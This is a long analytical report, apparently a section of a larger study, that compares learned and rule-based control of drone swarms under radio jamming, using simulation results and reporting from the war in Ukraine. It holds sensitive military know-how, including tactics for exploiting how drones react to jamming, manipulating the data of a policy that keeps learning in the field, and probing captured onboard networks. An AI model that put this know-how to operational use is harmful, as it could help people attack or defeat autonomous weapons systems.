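Self-play was meant to make the drones harder to exploit. Jiang tested this by training a new opponent against a frozen policy, and an early version of the test found a roughly tenfold advantage for self-play. But that version compared two policies that both avoided the target under the original reward. Jiang then corrected the reward and repeated the test, in which a lower opponent score means a less exploitable policy. The opponent averaged −0.39 against plain MAPPO and +0.24 against the self-play policy, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 0.31, so self-play no longer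 had an advantage. Jiang didn't train an opponent against the hand-written rules, and an enemy who studied them might find their direct approach easy to predict.

### Where learned policies win

Choi and colleagues compared their learned policy with three sets of hand-written rules in simulations where the drones exchanged no messages. Four drones had to follow a leader without knowing which drone it was. The first set of rules, PACNav, makes drones follow neighbours that fly a steady course. The second, VPF, reacts to how large neighbours and obstacles appear. The third combines standard flocking rules with a force that pushes drones away from obstacles. All the methods used the same simulated laser scanner, and the researchers tuned each one until it flocked similarly in open space. The table shows the percentage of 100 missions in which every drone reached the destination without a collision.

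| Environment | Learned | PACNav | Flocking rules | VPF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pillars at least 10 m apart | 99 | 96 | 93 | 80 |
| Pillars at least 5 m apart | 97 | 82 | 69 | 27 |
| Simplified forest | 97 | 38 | 34 | 6 |
| Realistic forest | 72 | 31 | 22 | 5 |

The researchers trained the learned policy among pillars but tuned the hand-written rules only in open space, so the comparison partly favours learning. But the forests were new to every method. From the closely spaced pillars to the realistic forest, the learned policy lost 25 percentage points and PACNav, the best set of hand-written rules, lost 51, so the hand-written rules were more brittle in this test.

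The learned policy was less reliable in larger groups. Its success rate among the closely spaced pillars fell from 97 percent with four followers, the number it had trained with, to 46 percent with ten. Part of the cause is that the larger group was 4.6 metres wide and had to fit through 5-metre gaps. The researchers didn't test the rules with ten followers.

Learned policies also did much better than hand-written rules in *Online Planning for Multi-UAV Pursuit-Evasion in Unknown Environments* (2024), where simulated drones chase a target around obstacles. The researchers tuned three sets of rules by systematically trying settings. In a scenario with a wall, the rules caught the target in about 1 percent of attempts, compared with 82 percent for MAPPO and 99 percent for the paper's learned method. With a narrow gap, the rules succeeded in 21 to 25 percent of attempts, and the two learned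 methods in 92 and 100 percent. The rules treated each drone as a moving point, which may explain some of the difference.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, a learned policy chose targets for four weapons facing 50 attacking drones and allowed less damage on average than a hand-written rule. The attackers followed predetermined routes and nobody jammed the defence, so the result shows that the policy performed better in ordinary conditions but does not show that it was more robust.

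Learning seems to help most when good rules are hard to write. An engineer can write a few lines of rules for flying to a known target, but rules for keeping a group together among trees or trapping a faster opponent behind a wall are much harder to write.

### Rules that depend on messages

Hand-written rules can fail badly when they rely on communication. Horaira tested several sets of rules for drones that use radio to claim positions in a picture. The hardest setting, described earlier, combined 50 percent message loss with a short radio range and other difficulties. The table shows how often 34 drones filled at least 95 percent of the positions.

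| Rules for claims | Normal conditions | Hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claims never expire | 100% | 5% |
| Claims expire, settings chosen by hand | 100% | 89% |
| Claims expire, settings tuned automatically | 100% | 99% |

When claims never expire, one mistaken claim can block a position permanently. The other two sets of rules also let drones bid again for more important positions, so expiry may not explain the whole improvement.

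The ranking reversed in another test, with an even shorter radio range and 80 percent message loss. Rules with permanent claims succeeded in 97 percent of runs, while the tuned rules with expiring claims succeeded in only 7 percent. So few messages arrived that claims could expire while their owners were still flying. A feature that protects a swarm in one environment can cause failure in another, even without a neural network.

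Tuning also makes the distinction between rules and learning less clear. An automatic search adjusted 17 parameters of another of Horaira's controllers by repeatedly running simulations, much as training adjusts a network, and raised its success rate in the hardest setting from 72 to 98 percent. Rules also don't automatically protect against false information, as Yao and colleagues' spoofing tests showed.

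### Coordination without messages

A swarm that doesn't exchange messages has no links between drones to jam. According to Choi and colleagues, other researchers have flown four drones through natural forests with PACNav, so communication-free flight doesn't require a learned policy. *Perception-Aware Multi-UAV Implicit Coordination in the Wild* (2026) also describes drones that coordinate by responding to one another's behaviour. It argues that methods based on shared information often need more reliable networks than are available outside the laboratory.

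Drones that don't exchange messages still need a way to find out what their teammates are doing. In *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief*, Mehlman, Mulchandani and colleagues (2026) tested one learned policy and changed only the information it received. Their simulated drones had to form a barrier between an enemy drone and five target areas. Given the full state of the simulation, they succeeded in 99.1 percent of 1,000 episodes.

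The researchers then removed this information and let each drone observe only one other drone at a time. In one version, every drone watched the enemy. Because the enemy moved towards weakly defended areas and away from the team, a second network could estimate the teammates' positions from its movements. The team succeeded in 74.7 percent of episodes.

In the other version, each drone observed whichever drone it was least certain about and used a model to predict the rest, and success fell to 9.8 percent. The model's predictions were based on the expert controller used to help train the policy, rather than on the policy the teammates were following, which may have made them less accurate. All three versions used the same policy, so the large differences between them show how much its performance depends on the information it receives.

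However, a team that watches the enemy becomes dependent on the enemy's behavior. Mehlman and colleagues tested against an enemy that followed a fixed policy, and they leave opponents that deliberately mislead the team to future work.

Poor training can also make missing information look more damaging than it is. *CoDiMAD* (Tao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studied three simulated robots chasing an opponent twice as fast as themselves. A MAPPO policy with information about the whole arena caught the opponent in 99.1 percent of episodes. A MAPPO policy trained only with what each robot could sense nearby caught it in 14.2 percent.

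The researchers then trained a third policy to imitate the fully informed one using only local sensing, and it caught the opponent in 90.6 percent of episodes. Missing information therefore explains at most about 9 percentage points of the original drop. The other 76 points came from how hard it is to discover teamwork by trial and error with a limited view.

Imitation can fail when the right action depends on teammates that a robot can't detect. If the informed policy goes left in half of these situations and right in the other half, a network that learns the average goes straight ahead. CoDiMAD learns the range of possible actions and picks one. In a task where robots push a heavy box together, it succeeded in 72.2 percent of episodes, compared with 6.5 percent for the averaging network. The fully informed policy succeeded in 98.2 percent, so local sensing was a greater handicap in this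 task.

### Which weaknesses come from learning?

Jamming will hurt any controller, learned or hand-written, if the task requires information that only a teammate has. A learned network can also come to depend on messages it could manage without, as the QMIX agents did in tests by Santos and colleagues. Hand-written rules can have the same flaw, but it is easier to find in a rule than in a network.

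A learned policy can also fit its simulator too closely. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 20 small ground robots on five tasks. Several methods produced neural controllers through artificial evolution, which keeps and varies the best-performing networks. Another method, Chocolate, automatically combined and tuned behaviours that engineers had written, such as moving towards a light. All the methods used the same simulator and the same number of simulation runs.

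The neural networks performed about as well as Chocolate in simulation, and sometimes better. Every method did worse on the real robots, but the networks' performance dropped much more, to only slightly better than moving at random. One likely cause was friction, because simulated robots slid past walls and one another while real ones got stuck. Chocolate could select from fewer behaviours, so it was less able to produce ones that relied on such errors in the simulator.

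These networks were evolved, not trained by reinforcement learning, and the robots didn't fly. Choi and colleagues' learned policy did transfer to real drones, which flew without collisions in two indoor and three outdoor settings. But the team reports one flight per setting and didn't fly the hand-written rules for comparison, so the flights can't show which approach loses more performance outside the simulator.

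## Can data collection and retraining keep up with electronic warfare?

Developers train a policy for the jamming they know about, but the enemy can then change its equipment or tactics. Retraining helps only if the new policy reaches the drones before conditions change again. The best evidence of how much time developers have comes from the war in Ukraine, but it concerns radios and antennas more than learned policies because people steer most small drones there.

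### How fast does jamming change?

Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Before 2024, Russian jammers brought down many of them by blocking the radio link that carries the pilot's commands. In spring 2024, Ukrainian teams widely introduced new software for the drones' radios and flight controllers that encrypted the commands and could switch channels automatically. Jamming the command link stopped bringing drones down, and Russian forces turned to jamming the video link instead (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, *Speed and Risk*, 2026).

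Pilots also moved to new frequencies. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study based on 38 interviews, reports that control links worked mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023 and had spread across 300 to 1,200 megahertz by 2025. Covering the wider range takes more jammers, and Molloy finds that defenders still don't have enough along the front.

Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming because the pilot's commands and the video travel through a thin cable that unwinds behind the drone. Molloy reports that a Ukrainian radio expert first documented Russian models on 7 March 2024, and that Ukraine copied them within a week. Producing them in large numbers took much longer. One of Molloy's interviewees had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022, but 500 metres of cable cost $1,000 at the time.

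Russia's fibre-optic drones helped make Ukraine's position in the Russian region of Kursk unsustainable by March 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its procurement agency in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received over 92 percent as many again (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total*). Even so, an officer quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) said in January that the state met at most about a third of units' demand. By September 2026, 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard were fibre-optic, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, *20% to 70%*, 2026). Ukraine copied the idea in a week, but the National Guard took about two and a half years to switch most of its fleet to fibre-optic drones.

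Long-range drones depend more on satellite navigation than on a pilot's radio link. Russia has fitted its drones with antennas that combine several receiving elements to suppress interference from particular directions. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in September that Russian drones would soon carry 20-element antennas. By November, Ukraine needed roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone, according to *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026).

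### How long does an advantage last?

"Any advantage you get is temporary," the analyst Thomas Withington says in Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026). Estimates of how long an advantage lasts vary widely. An article from the think tank CEPA gives two from mid-2025. Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst, found that both sides developed new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the cycle at a few months, and sometimes a few weeks. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025) reports that Russian changes follow Ukrainian innovations by three to six months.

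Advantages unrelated to jamming can also shrink quickly. According to *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* (Mukhina, 2026), Russia's jet-powered drones were getting past nearly half of Ukraine's air defences in October 2026. Two months later, Ukraine's commander-in-chief said his forces were shooting down 80 percent of them (Fenbert, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, 2026).

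Some advantages last much longer. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes visiting a Ukrainian workshop in January 2026 and reports that the adapted control links had proved "remarkably resistant" to Russian jamming. By then the links had been in wide use for almost two years, but developers had kept adding features, and the video links remained vulnerable.

Schwennesen also judges that Russian forces are far more effective at drowning out signals with broadband noise than at systematic deception. That would favour learned policies, because noise mainly causes missing messages, which are easier to train for than false ones. By contrast, *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards spoofing and corrupted data packets. It attributes this shift to better satellite navigation equipment on Russian drones, so it seems to be describing Ukraine's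 defences. If so, both reports could be right, and a Russian swarm would face more deception than a Ukrainian one.

Conditions also differ between places and types of drone at any one time. Ukraine's 7th Air Assault Corps claims in *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025) that it suppresses up to 95 percent of enemy drones electronically, but it published the figure on a day honouring electronic warfare specialists and doesn't explain how it counts. Over Kyiv, jamming blocks drones that rely on GPS or radio, but autonomous ones still hit the city, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*. A policy may therefore face larger differences between two parts of the front than between one month and the next.

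### From a new jammer to a new policy

Suppose an enemy introduces a jammer that an existing swarm policy can't handle. Updating the policy takes six steps:

1. The unit notices the change. Confirming a moderate rise in failures can take dozens of missions.
2. The drones or their operators record what happened, including where each drone was and which messages arrived.
3. Engineers add the new interference to the simulator. A recording covers only the paths that the drones flew, and a new policy will fly others, so the engineers need a model of the jammer that works everywhere.
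4. The software retrains the policy.
5. Engineers test the new policy under both old and new conditions, because retraining can damage existing skills, as it did in the StarCraft battles with neutral agents.
6. The unit loads the new policy onto every drone. If a swarm mixes old and new versions, the drones may misread one another, because separately trained networks can use different codes in their messages.

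If conditions change every $T$ days and the whole response takes $R$ days, the policy is out of date for the first $R$ days after each change. The share of time for which it is current is therefore at most

$$1-\frac{R}{T}$$

or zero if the response takes longer than the conditions last.

Evidence from the war gives rough values for $T$ and $R$. Bendett's range puts $T$ at 14 to 90 days, and the longest lag in the Defense.info analysis puts it at about 180. For $R$, Molloy reports that major changes to long-range drones take four to six weeks. Schwennesen and colleagues quote the founder of a Ukrainian drone company as saying that Ukrainian firms improve their products every week. He was arguing with the head of a German arms manufacturer, so seven days is probably optimistic for a major change.

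| Time between changes | Current with a 7-day response | Current with a 28-day response | Current with a 42-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 days | 92% | 69% | 53% |
| 180 days | 96% | 84% | 77% |

These response times come from drone hardware and conventional software, and retraining a learned policy might take more or less time. The percentages are upper limits, because a retrained policy may not recover its full performance.

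Computing probably takes up a small part of the response time, though harder tasks may need longer training. The computing time that Li and colleagues reported for their 82,620 tests works out to about 75 hours per policy, or three days on a single graphics card, for training and testing. Suppose a response takes 28 days, including three days of computing, and conditions change every 90 days. The policy would then be current 69 percent of the time. Eliminating the computing time would raise that to 72 percent, while halving the other 25 days would raise it to 83 percent.

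### What do combat records leave out?

Faster computers can't help if the simulator models the wrong kind of jamming, and combat records can give a misleading picture of jamming because data stored on board a drone is lost when it crashes behind enemy lines. Such losses are routine. According to Molloy, Ukraine used up an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025.

The surviving records can make jamming look much milder than it is. Suppose 50 drones fly through light jamming and lose 10 percent of their messages, while another 50 fly through heavy jamming and lose 70 percent. The average message loss is 40 percent. If 90 percent of the drones return from light jamming but only 20 percent return from heavy jamming, developers get 45 logs of light jamming and 10 of heavy jamming. The average message loss in those logs is about 21 percent.

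If the unit knows which drones flew into heavy jamming, developers can correct the average by giving more weight to the logs from those that returned. For example, if ten of fifty drones returned, developers can count each of the ten logs five times. This works only if the drones that returned met the same conditions as the ones that didn't. They may have returned because their blackouts were shorter, and if a blackout brought down every drone it affected, no correction can recover its details.

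Live video can survive the loss of a drone because the operator's equipment receives it during the flight. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered 2 million hours of footage by December 2024, according to The Japan Times (2024). But jamming the video link degrades the recordings, so they are probably worst where the interference is strongest.

Developers also need to know the radio conditions at each moment. Some units already measure them. Recent versions of the Ukrainian control software show the pilot live interference statistics, and Laichter and Moroziuk describe a headquarters screen that shows nearby radio activity. Saving these measurements with flight data would help, but a scan from the ground can't replace one from the air, because a jammer's effect depends on where the receiving drone is.

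Both sides have good reason to keep the power, frequencies and timing of their jammers secret, but secrecy isn't complete. According to Schwennesen and colleagues, Russian engineers have recovered the Ukrainian control software and studied it for their own use. A captured jammer could reveal similar details.

Even accurate flight records can give a false picture of jamming, because each side changes its behaviour in response to the other. An officer showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up a jammer, and the Russian drones had begun to avoid the area. Records of the later flights would therefore contain little jamming, although the jammer was still there. A policy trained on them could learn that jamming is rare and send drones back into the jammed area.

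### Half a million hours of video

In June 2026, the US company Enabled Intelligence announced a collection of more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine. The footage is labelled for detecting objects in the air, classifying vehicles and identifying activity on the ground. The company's chief executive said it covers real weather and terrain that a simulation can't reproduce, but he didn't disclose where it came from (DefenseScoop, *Data from 'half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, 2026).

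Such footage can train a network to recognise a tank, but training a swarm to coordinate requires records of what each drone observed, which messages it sent and received, what it did next, and whether the mission succeeded. The public description of the collection does not mention radio measurements, messages or flight commands. If the footage comes mainly from individually piloted drones, it also contains few examples of the coordination that a swarm policy has to learn.

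Ukraine's official dataset has a similar focus. The Avengers Labs platform has 5 million labelled frames of targets such as tanks, artillery, infantry and drones (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). The images come from cameras and infrared sensors (Antoniuk, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, 2026). Up to 12 British companies may train models on the data, but they can't take it out of Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, 2026). Russia's defence ministry has opened its own service, which gives drone developers access to combat data (Militarnyi, *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*).

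Video can still help a swarm indirectly. The Ukrainian ministry describes drones that follow an operator-selected target on their own in the last stage of a flight. A drone that recognises targets with its own camera needs fewer messages, so jamming affects it less.

Footage may also show the effects of jamming. Schwennesen explains that jamming fills a pilot's analogue video with static, known as "snow". If a collection keeps the footage with static, developers could measure how often interruptions occur and how long they last. These measurements would describe the link from a drone to its pilot, which may fail at different times from the links between drones.

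### Where can developers test under jamming?

A test range can supply much of what combat records lack, because engineers know the jammer's settings, can record every message, and can recover the drones that crash. But permission to jam is harder to get. In the United States, the Department of Defense, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission all have approval procedures for tests that interfere with GPS or communications (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*).

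Albon reports on a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon organisation that works with commercial technology companies, invited five firms to fly drones and test radios against simulated jamming of navigation and control links. Most of the firms had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. At first, the drones struggled to stay on their routes and track targets, partly because of the jamming and partly because the technology wasn't ready. Several companies made progress during the trial, which suggests that engineers can fix some problems quickly if they can watch a system fail and try again the next day.

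The Defense Innovation Unit also set up a task force, the Range Strike Group, to make such tests easier to arrange. In July 2025, the group was still defining the problem and identifying the rules that hinder testing, and it planned to recommend solutions to other parts of the Pentagon. A separate competition, Project G.I., called for drones ready for small military units to use when communications are disrupted, and included live demonstrations with military operators.

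More access to ranges would shorten the testing step, but developers still wouldn't know what the enemy will do next. One of the group's leaders said the purpose was to test against a "notional threat", meaning one that the organisers devise. Four days of flights also can't provide the experience that training requires. If ten drones fly for 20 minutes and each makes ten decisions a second, they produce 120,000 steps. Choi and colleagues' training used 500 million steps, which would take more than 4,000 such flights. Range data is therefore more useful for correcting a simulator than for replacing it.

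### Can developers avoid the race?

Developers could try to make retraining unnecessary by training with a very wide range of disruptions from the start. If this range already covers a share $c$ of the enemy's changes, only the others make the policy out of date, and the limit becomes

$$1-(1-c)\frac{R}{T}$$

With a 28-day response and 90 days between changes, covering half of the changes raises the limit from 69 to 84 percent.

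For a policy that controls only flight, $c$ could be fairly high. Such a policy has no input for radio frequency, so the move from 868 megahertz to other bands does not affect it directly. It receives only the consequences of jamming, such as missing messages or a lost satellite position, and many different jammers have the same consequences. A new jammer matters mainly if it changes the pattern of these consequences, for example by causing longer blackouts or cutting off half the swarm at once. By contrast, a policy that chooses radio channels, like the one Abolhassani and colleagues trained, has to deal with every change in the jammer's behaviour.

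Training with random disruptions prepares drones poorly for an enemy who studies how they react. Some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal. The officer told Laichter and Moroziuk that his unit switches its jammer off when a drone turns back, waits for it to advance, and switches the jammer on again. The drone goes back and forth until it runs out of fuel. Each interruption is ordinary, and the harm comes from timing them to the drone's response. Random disruptions are unlikely to produce that sequence in training, although worst-case training might. Training on a wider range of disruptions can also make a policy overcautious.

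Another option is to let the policy keep learning during use. This removes the wait for a new version, but the drones rarely have data showing why a mission failed, and those that meet the worst conditions may not return with their data. Sending the data by radio requires the links that the enemy is jamming. An enemy could also exploit this learning by jamming weakly for several weeks, until the policy learns to rely heavily on messages, and then jamming at full power in a decisive attack.

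A safer version keeps the network fixed and has it infer the current conditions from recent readings, as ARMOR does. The drone can then adapt during a single flight, but it can recognise only disruption similar to what it saw in training, so this method still depends on a good simulator.

Frequent software updates from the front have the strongest combat record, because they helped keep Ukraine's control links working. In the units that Schwennesen and colleagues visited, drone operators work closely with the people who modify the drones, and some do both jobs, which shortens the time needed to notice a problem and distribute a fix. Schwennesen and colleagues also warn that last-minute changes can alter a system after its official review.

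That risk is greater for a learned policy. An engineer who changes a radio's list of channels can check that list, whereas retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the new jammer. Units could limit the risk by updating the radio software often and the flight policy rarely. If better channel switching brings message loss back to a level the policy was trained on, the policy doesn't need to change. If the radio can't restore the link, the drones have to rely on whatever the policy learned to do without messages.

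## How do the drone groups used in Ukraine cope with jamming?

Ukrainian units fly some drones in groups under jamming. The publicly described groups are small or follow routes planned before take-off, and pilots fly most other attack drones one at a time. Many drones carry a neural network, usually to recognise and follow a target, which a drone can do alone. News reports often call both targeting and coordination "AI", although jamming affects them in opposite ways.

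### Learned targeting and learned coordination

A targeting network learns from labelled images, without teammates or trial and error. It takes the picture from the drone's own camera and marks the objects it recognises. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law built its system on YOLO ("you only look once"), an open-source object-recognition program, according to DroneXL (2026). A pilot picks a target on the video feed and switches the system on. The drone then flies the last 400 to 500 metres by itself, which takes at most 20 seconds at 25 metres a second.

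If jamming cuts the link during those seconds, the company's TFL-1 module continues the attack (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, 2026, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*). Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to install targeting networks. The technology can be simple. The Kyiv Independent compares it to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera.

Coordination is different because the right choice for one drone depends on what the others are doing. Suppose ten drones attack ten vehicles, and each drone recognises vehicles perfectly but picks one at random without exchanging messages. On average, they attack only about 6.5 different vehicles ($10\times(1-0.9^{10})$). Better recognition wouldn't raise that number, but exchanging messages or dividing up the targets before take-off would.

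Neural networks for targeting are used much more widely than coordination between drones. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, Valle (2026) reported in June that people still flew the drones by hand, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch. According to Resilience Media, lone operators fly most FPV drones one at a time over Starlink satellite links. In *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, Kryzhanivska (2026) reports that Serhii Kupriienko, head of the swarm software company Swarmer, acknowledged that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread. His admission is more credible because his company would benefit from the opposite impression.

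Several autonomous drones can fly at once without coordinating. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) recounts a manufacturer's claim that two years earlier, ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and killed two Russian soldiers. Each drone could have followed those instructions alone. This was a single test, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

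### Swarmer's teams of three

The best-documented groups use Swarmer's software. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, describes a typical team of one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each carrying up to 25 small bombs. The crew is an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets the search area, marks targets in the reconnaissance drone's video and orders the strike. The software then decides when each bomber attacks, based on its distance from the target and its remaining battery and bombs.

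One Ukrainian unit had used the system more than 100 times. Swarmer had tested it with up to 25 drones, although the design allows for 690. A typical team has three people for three drones, so the system doesn't yet let one person do the work of many pilots.

Kryzhanivska also cites more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or about 4,000 a month. That figure shows wide use of the software, but not how many missions involved a group, encountered jamming or succeeded.

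Swarmer has not disclosed how its drones coordinate. The descriptions mention an "AI engine" and machine-learning models that draw on mission data, but leave unclear whether a neural network learned to divide the work. Kupriienko says the drones act within predefined priorities, which suggests engineers wrote at least some of the rules. Choosing between two bombers by distance, battery and bombs doesn't require a neural network.

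The operator can transmit to the group only once a minute, so the drones have to act on their own in between. An interruption that falls between two transmissions does not affect this link. But an order to abort may have to wait up to a minute, and a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 900 metres in that time.

The limit applies to the operator's transmissions, and the drones may exchange much more among themselves. Kupriienko describes a leaderless design in which the drones share data continuously and each knows everything about the others. If one is destroyed, the rest redistribute its work or approach the target from other directions. Without a leader, no single loss disables the group, but keeping every drone fully informed becomes much harder as the group grows.

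Suppose every drone broadcasts its state once a second, and each receiver has an independent 10 percent chance of missing each broadcast. In a group of $n$ drones, everyone has the latest information only if all $n(n-1)$ receptions succeed, which has a probability of

$$0.9^{\,n(n-1)}$$

If every drone sends a report to every other drone, and each report independently has a 90 percent chance of arriving, the chance that all of them arrive is 53 percent for three drones and about 1 in 13,000 for ten. In a group of ten, some drones will therefore almost always be working from old reports. A large group needs rules that work even when its drones have different information, while a team of three can more often rely on complete updates.

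Kupriienko says that developers must design for lost communication, navigation errors and faulty payloads, but he doesn't describe what Swarmer's drones do when their links to one another fail. It may help that the bombers continue to attack until they recognise that the target has been destroyed. If each bomber can judge this with its own camera, a misunderstanding about whose turn it is will waste time or bombs, but the bombers can still destroy the target.

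Swarmer has also chosen to strengthen the link, announcing in April 2026 that its next system would include jam-resistant radios from the Ukrainian company HIMERA. TechUkraine's *The Contested-Environment Standard* (2026) argues that more advanced autonomy paradoxically relies more on a stable data link, and presents the partnership as an answer. The article promotes the product, which gives TechUkraine a reason to stress the problem. Still, Swarmer would have less need for better radios if its drones coordinated equally well without communicating.

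### Auterion's upgrade

Auterion, a US-German company, separates targeting from coordination in its products. Its Skynode S module, a small computer and flight controller, can guide one drone to a target selected by an operator. Its Nemyx software adds communication between drones and lets them attack several targets together.

In September 2025, Auterion was shipping more than 33,000 Skynode units to Ukraine, all of which could receive the Nemyx upgrade (McNabb, 2025). This figure counts modules, not drones that have flown as a swarm. Army Recognition describes Skynode as already deployed in Ukraine and Nemyx as something Auterion was prepared to add. In April 2026, the company was still planning to supply thousands of drones able to use Nemyx, according to *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* (Rozouvan, 2026).

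The documented swarms flew in tests. Auterion's *Introducing Nemyx* reports that one operator struck three targets simultaneously in a live-fire test in the United States. The company's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Resilience Media that it had also demonstrated a 22-drone swarm with the US Marine Corps. Neither number measures performance under jamming or shows how many Nemyx missions Ukrainian units have flown.

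Auterion doesn't say in these descriptions whether the coordination is learned or rule-based, and it doesn't fully explain what happens without a link. iHLS's *New Drone Swarm Software Enables Cross-Manufacturer Coordination*, which draws on the company's press release, repeats the claim that drones can stay coordinated without satellite navigation or communication. That could mean that the radios resist jamming, that the drones carry out a plan they already share, or that each drone continues towards its own target. Of these, only jam-resistant radios would let the group reassign a destroyed drone's target.

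### Routes planned before take-off

*Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group, so the drones can avoid one another without negotiating in flight. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry doesn't disclose how the route planner works.

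The Da Vinci Wolves, an assault battalion and one of the first regular users of the system, doubled their cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry gives no number of flights or drones lost, and other changes during that month could have contributed. But planning alone could plausibly produce such a gain. For example, if a delivery flight takes 20 minutes but needs a pilot only for the last three, one operator could guide in a new drone every three minutes. That is 20 deliveries an hour instead of three, as long as there are enough drones and people to load them.

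A fixed plan can also fail when a drone falls behind schedule. Suppose two routes cross and the plan has the drones reach the crossing 30 seconds apart, which is 450 metres at 15 metres a second. If a headwind delays the first drone by 30 seconds, both arrive together, and they need different altitudes, onboard sensors or a message to avoid colliding.

The ministry's description of the drones doesn't support its claim that they are "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. The ministry says secure communications allow the drones to stay oriented, and an operator also needs a link to control them manually at the destination. It doesn't explain what a drone does if that link fails before the operator takes over.

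### Autonomous Shaheds over Kyiv

Russia's Shaheds, one-way attack drones of Iranian design, can attack a city without any link, but apparently with little accuracy. On 2 December 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, wrote that one electronic warfare "dome" over Kyiv blocks GPS guidance and another blocks radio control. UNITED24 Media reported that Russia was therefore shelling the city "practically 'at random'" with autonomously guided Shaheds.

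According to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a study of Russian autonomous weapons, these drones can navigate by comparing camera images with the terrain, as American cruise missiles did in the 1980s. Some can lock on to a target and continue after losing contact with an operator. The software runs on small computers that cost about $100 (Kryzhanivska, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 2026).

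Beskrestnov also described how AI-guided drones respond to jamming. The standard program keeps a drone searching for a target while it has fuel, and a different program makes it strike anywhere, according to *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report. Under either program, the drone remains dangerous but may not hit the target its operators intended. Reaching Kyiv is therefore a much easier test than completing a particular mission there. Beskrestnov's post gives no count of the autonomous drones launched, shot down or lost, so a success rate can't be calculated from it.

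His claim is also not evidence of learned coordination. According to Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), Shaheds generally follow assigned routes, and no public evidence shows hundreds of them negotiating targets or redistributing missions after losses. Some decoys may relay communications during raids, which could be a step towards coordination. But a hundred drones that attack at the same time on separate routes can overload air defences without exchanging messages, in which case jamming the links between them would have no effect.

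Putting the software on board creates a different weakness, because an enemy can capture it. After a Russian drone chose its own target and killed three people, Ukrainian investigators found its Nvidia computer in the wreckage with readable, unencrypted object-recognition software (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). An enemy who recovers such a network can look for inputs that mislead it, as with a recovered coordination policy.

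### What these designs avoid, and what they give up

The designs used in Ukraine limit several of the failures found in simulation, but each does so by giving up some of a swarm's intended benefits.

| Design choice | Failure it limits | Capability it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The operator transmits once a minute | Short interruptions disrupt the group | Quick changes of target and quick aborts |
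| Software plans the routes before take-off | Lost or late messages make drones choose conflicting routes | Joint response to losses, delays and new threats |
| Three drones form a team | Drones work from different information, or the group splits | Wide coverage and spare drones to replace losses |
| A person selects the target | A decoy or unfamiliar object misleads the drone's choice | Attacks on targets found after the link has failed |

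Swarmer's drones also take no evasive action when fired on. This makes them easier to hit, but an opponent can't provoke them into a bad manoeuvre the way the adversarial blocker provoked the simulated runner.

Small groups can still depend heavily on messages. In Swarmer's typical team, the bombers rely on the reconnaissance drone for the target's location, much as agents relied on each other for information in the simulated tasks where performance collapsed without communication. Interruptions therefore do the least harm when the target stays still.

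Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, shows how much planning can achieve against stationary targets. Ukraine used 117 FPV drones that it had secretly positioned deep inside Russia. According to Militarnyi, the drones didn't act as a collective, and the coordination came from 18 months of preparation. A unit that discovers a moving column of vehicles doesn't have months to prepare.

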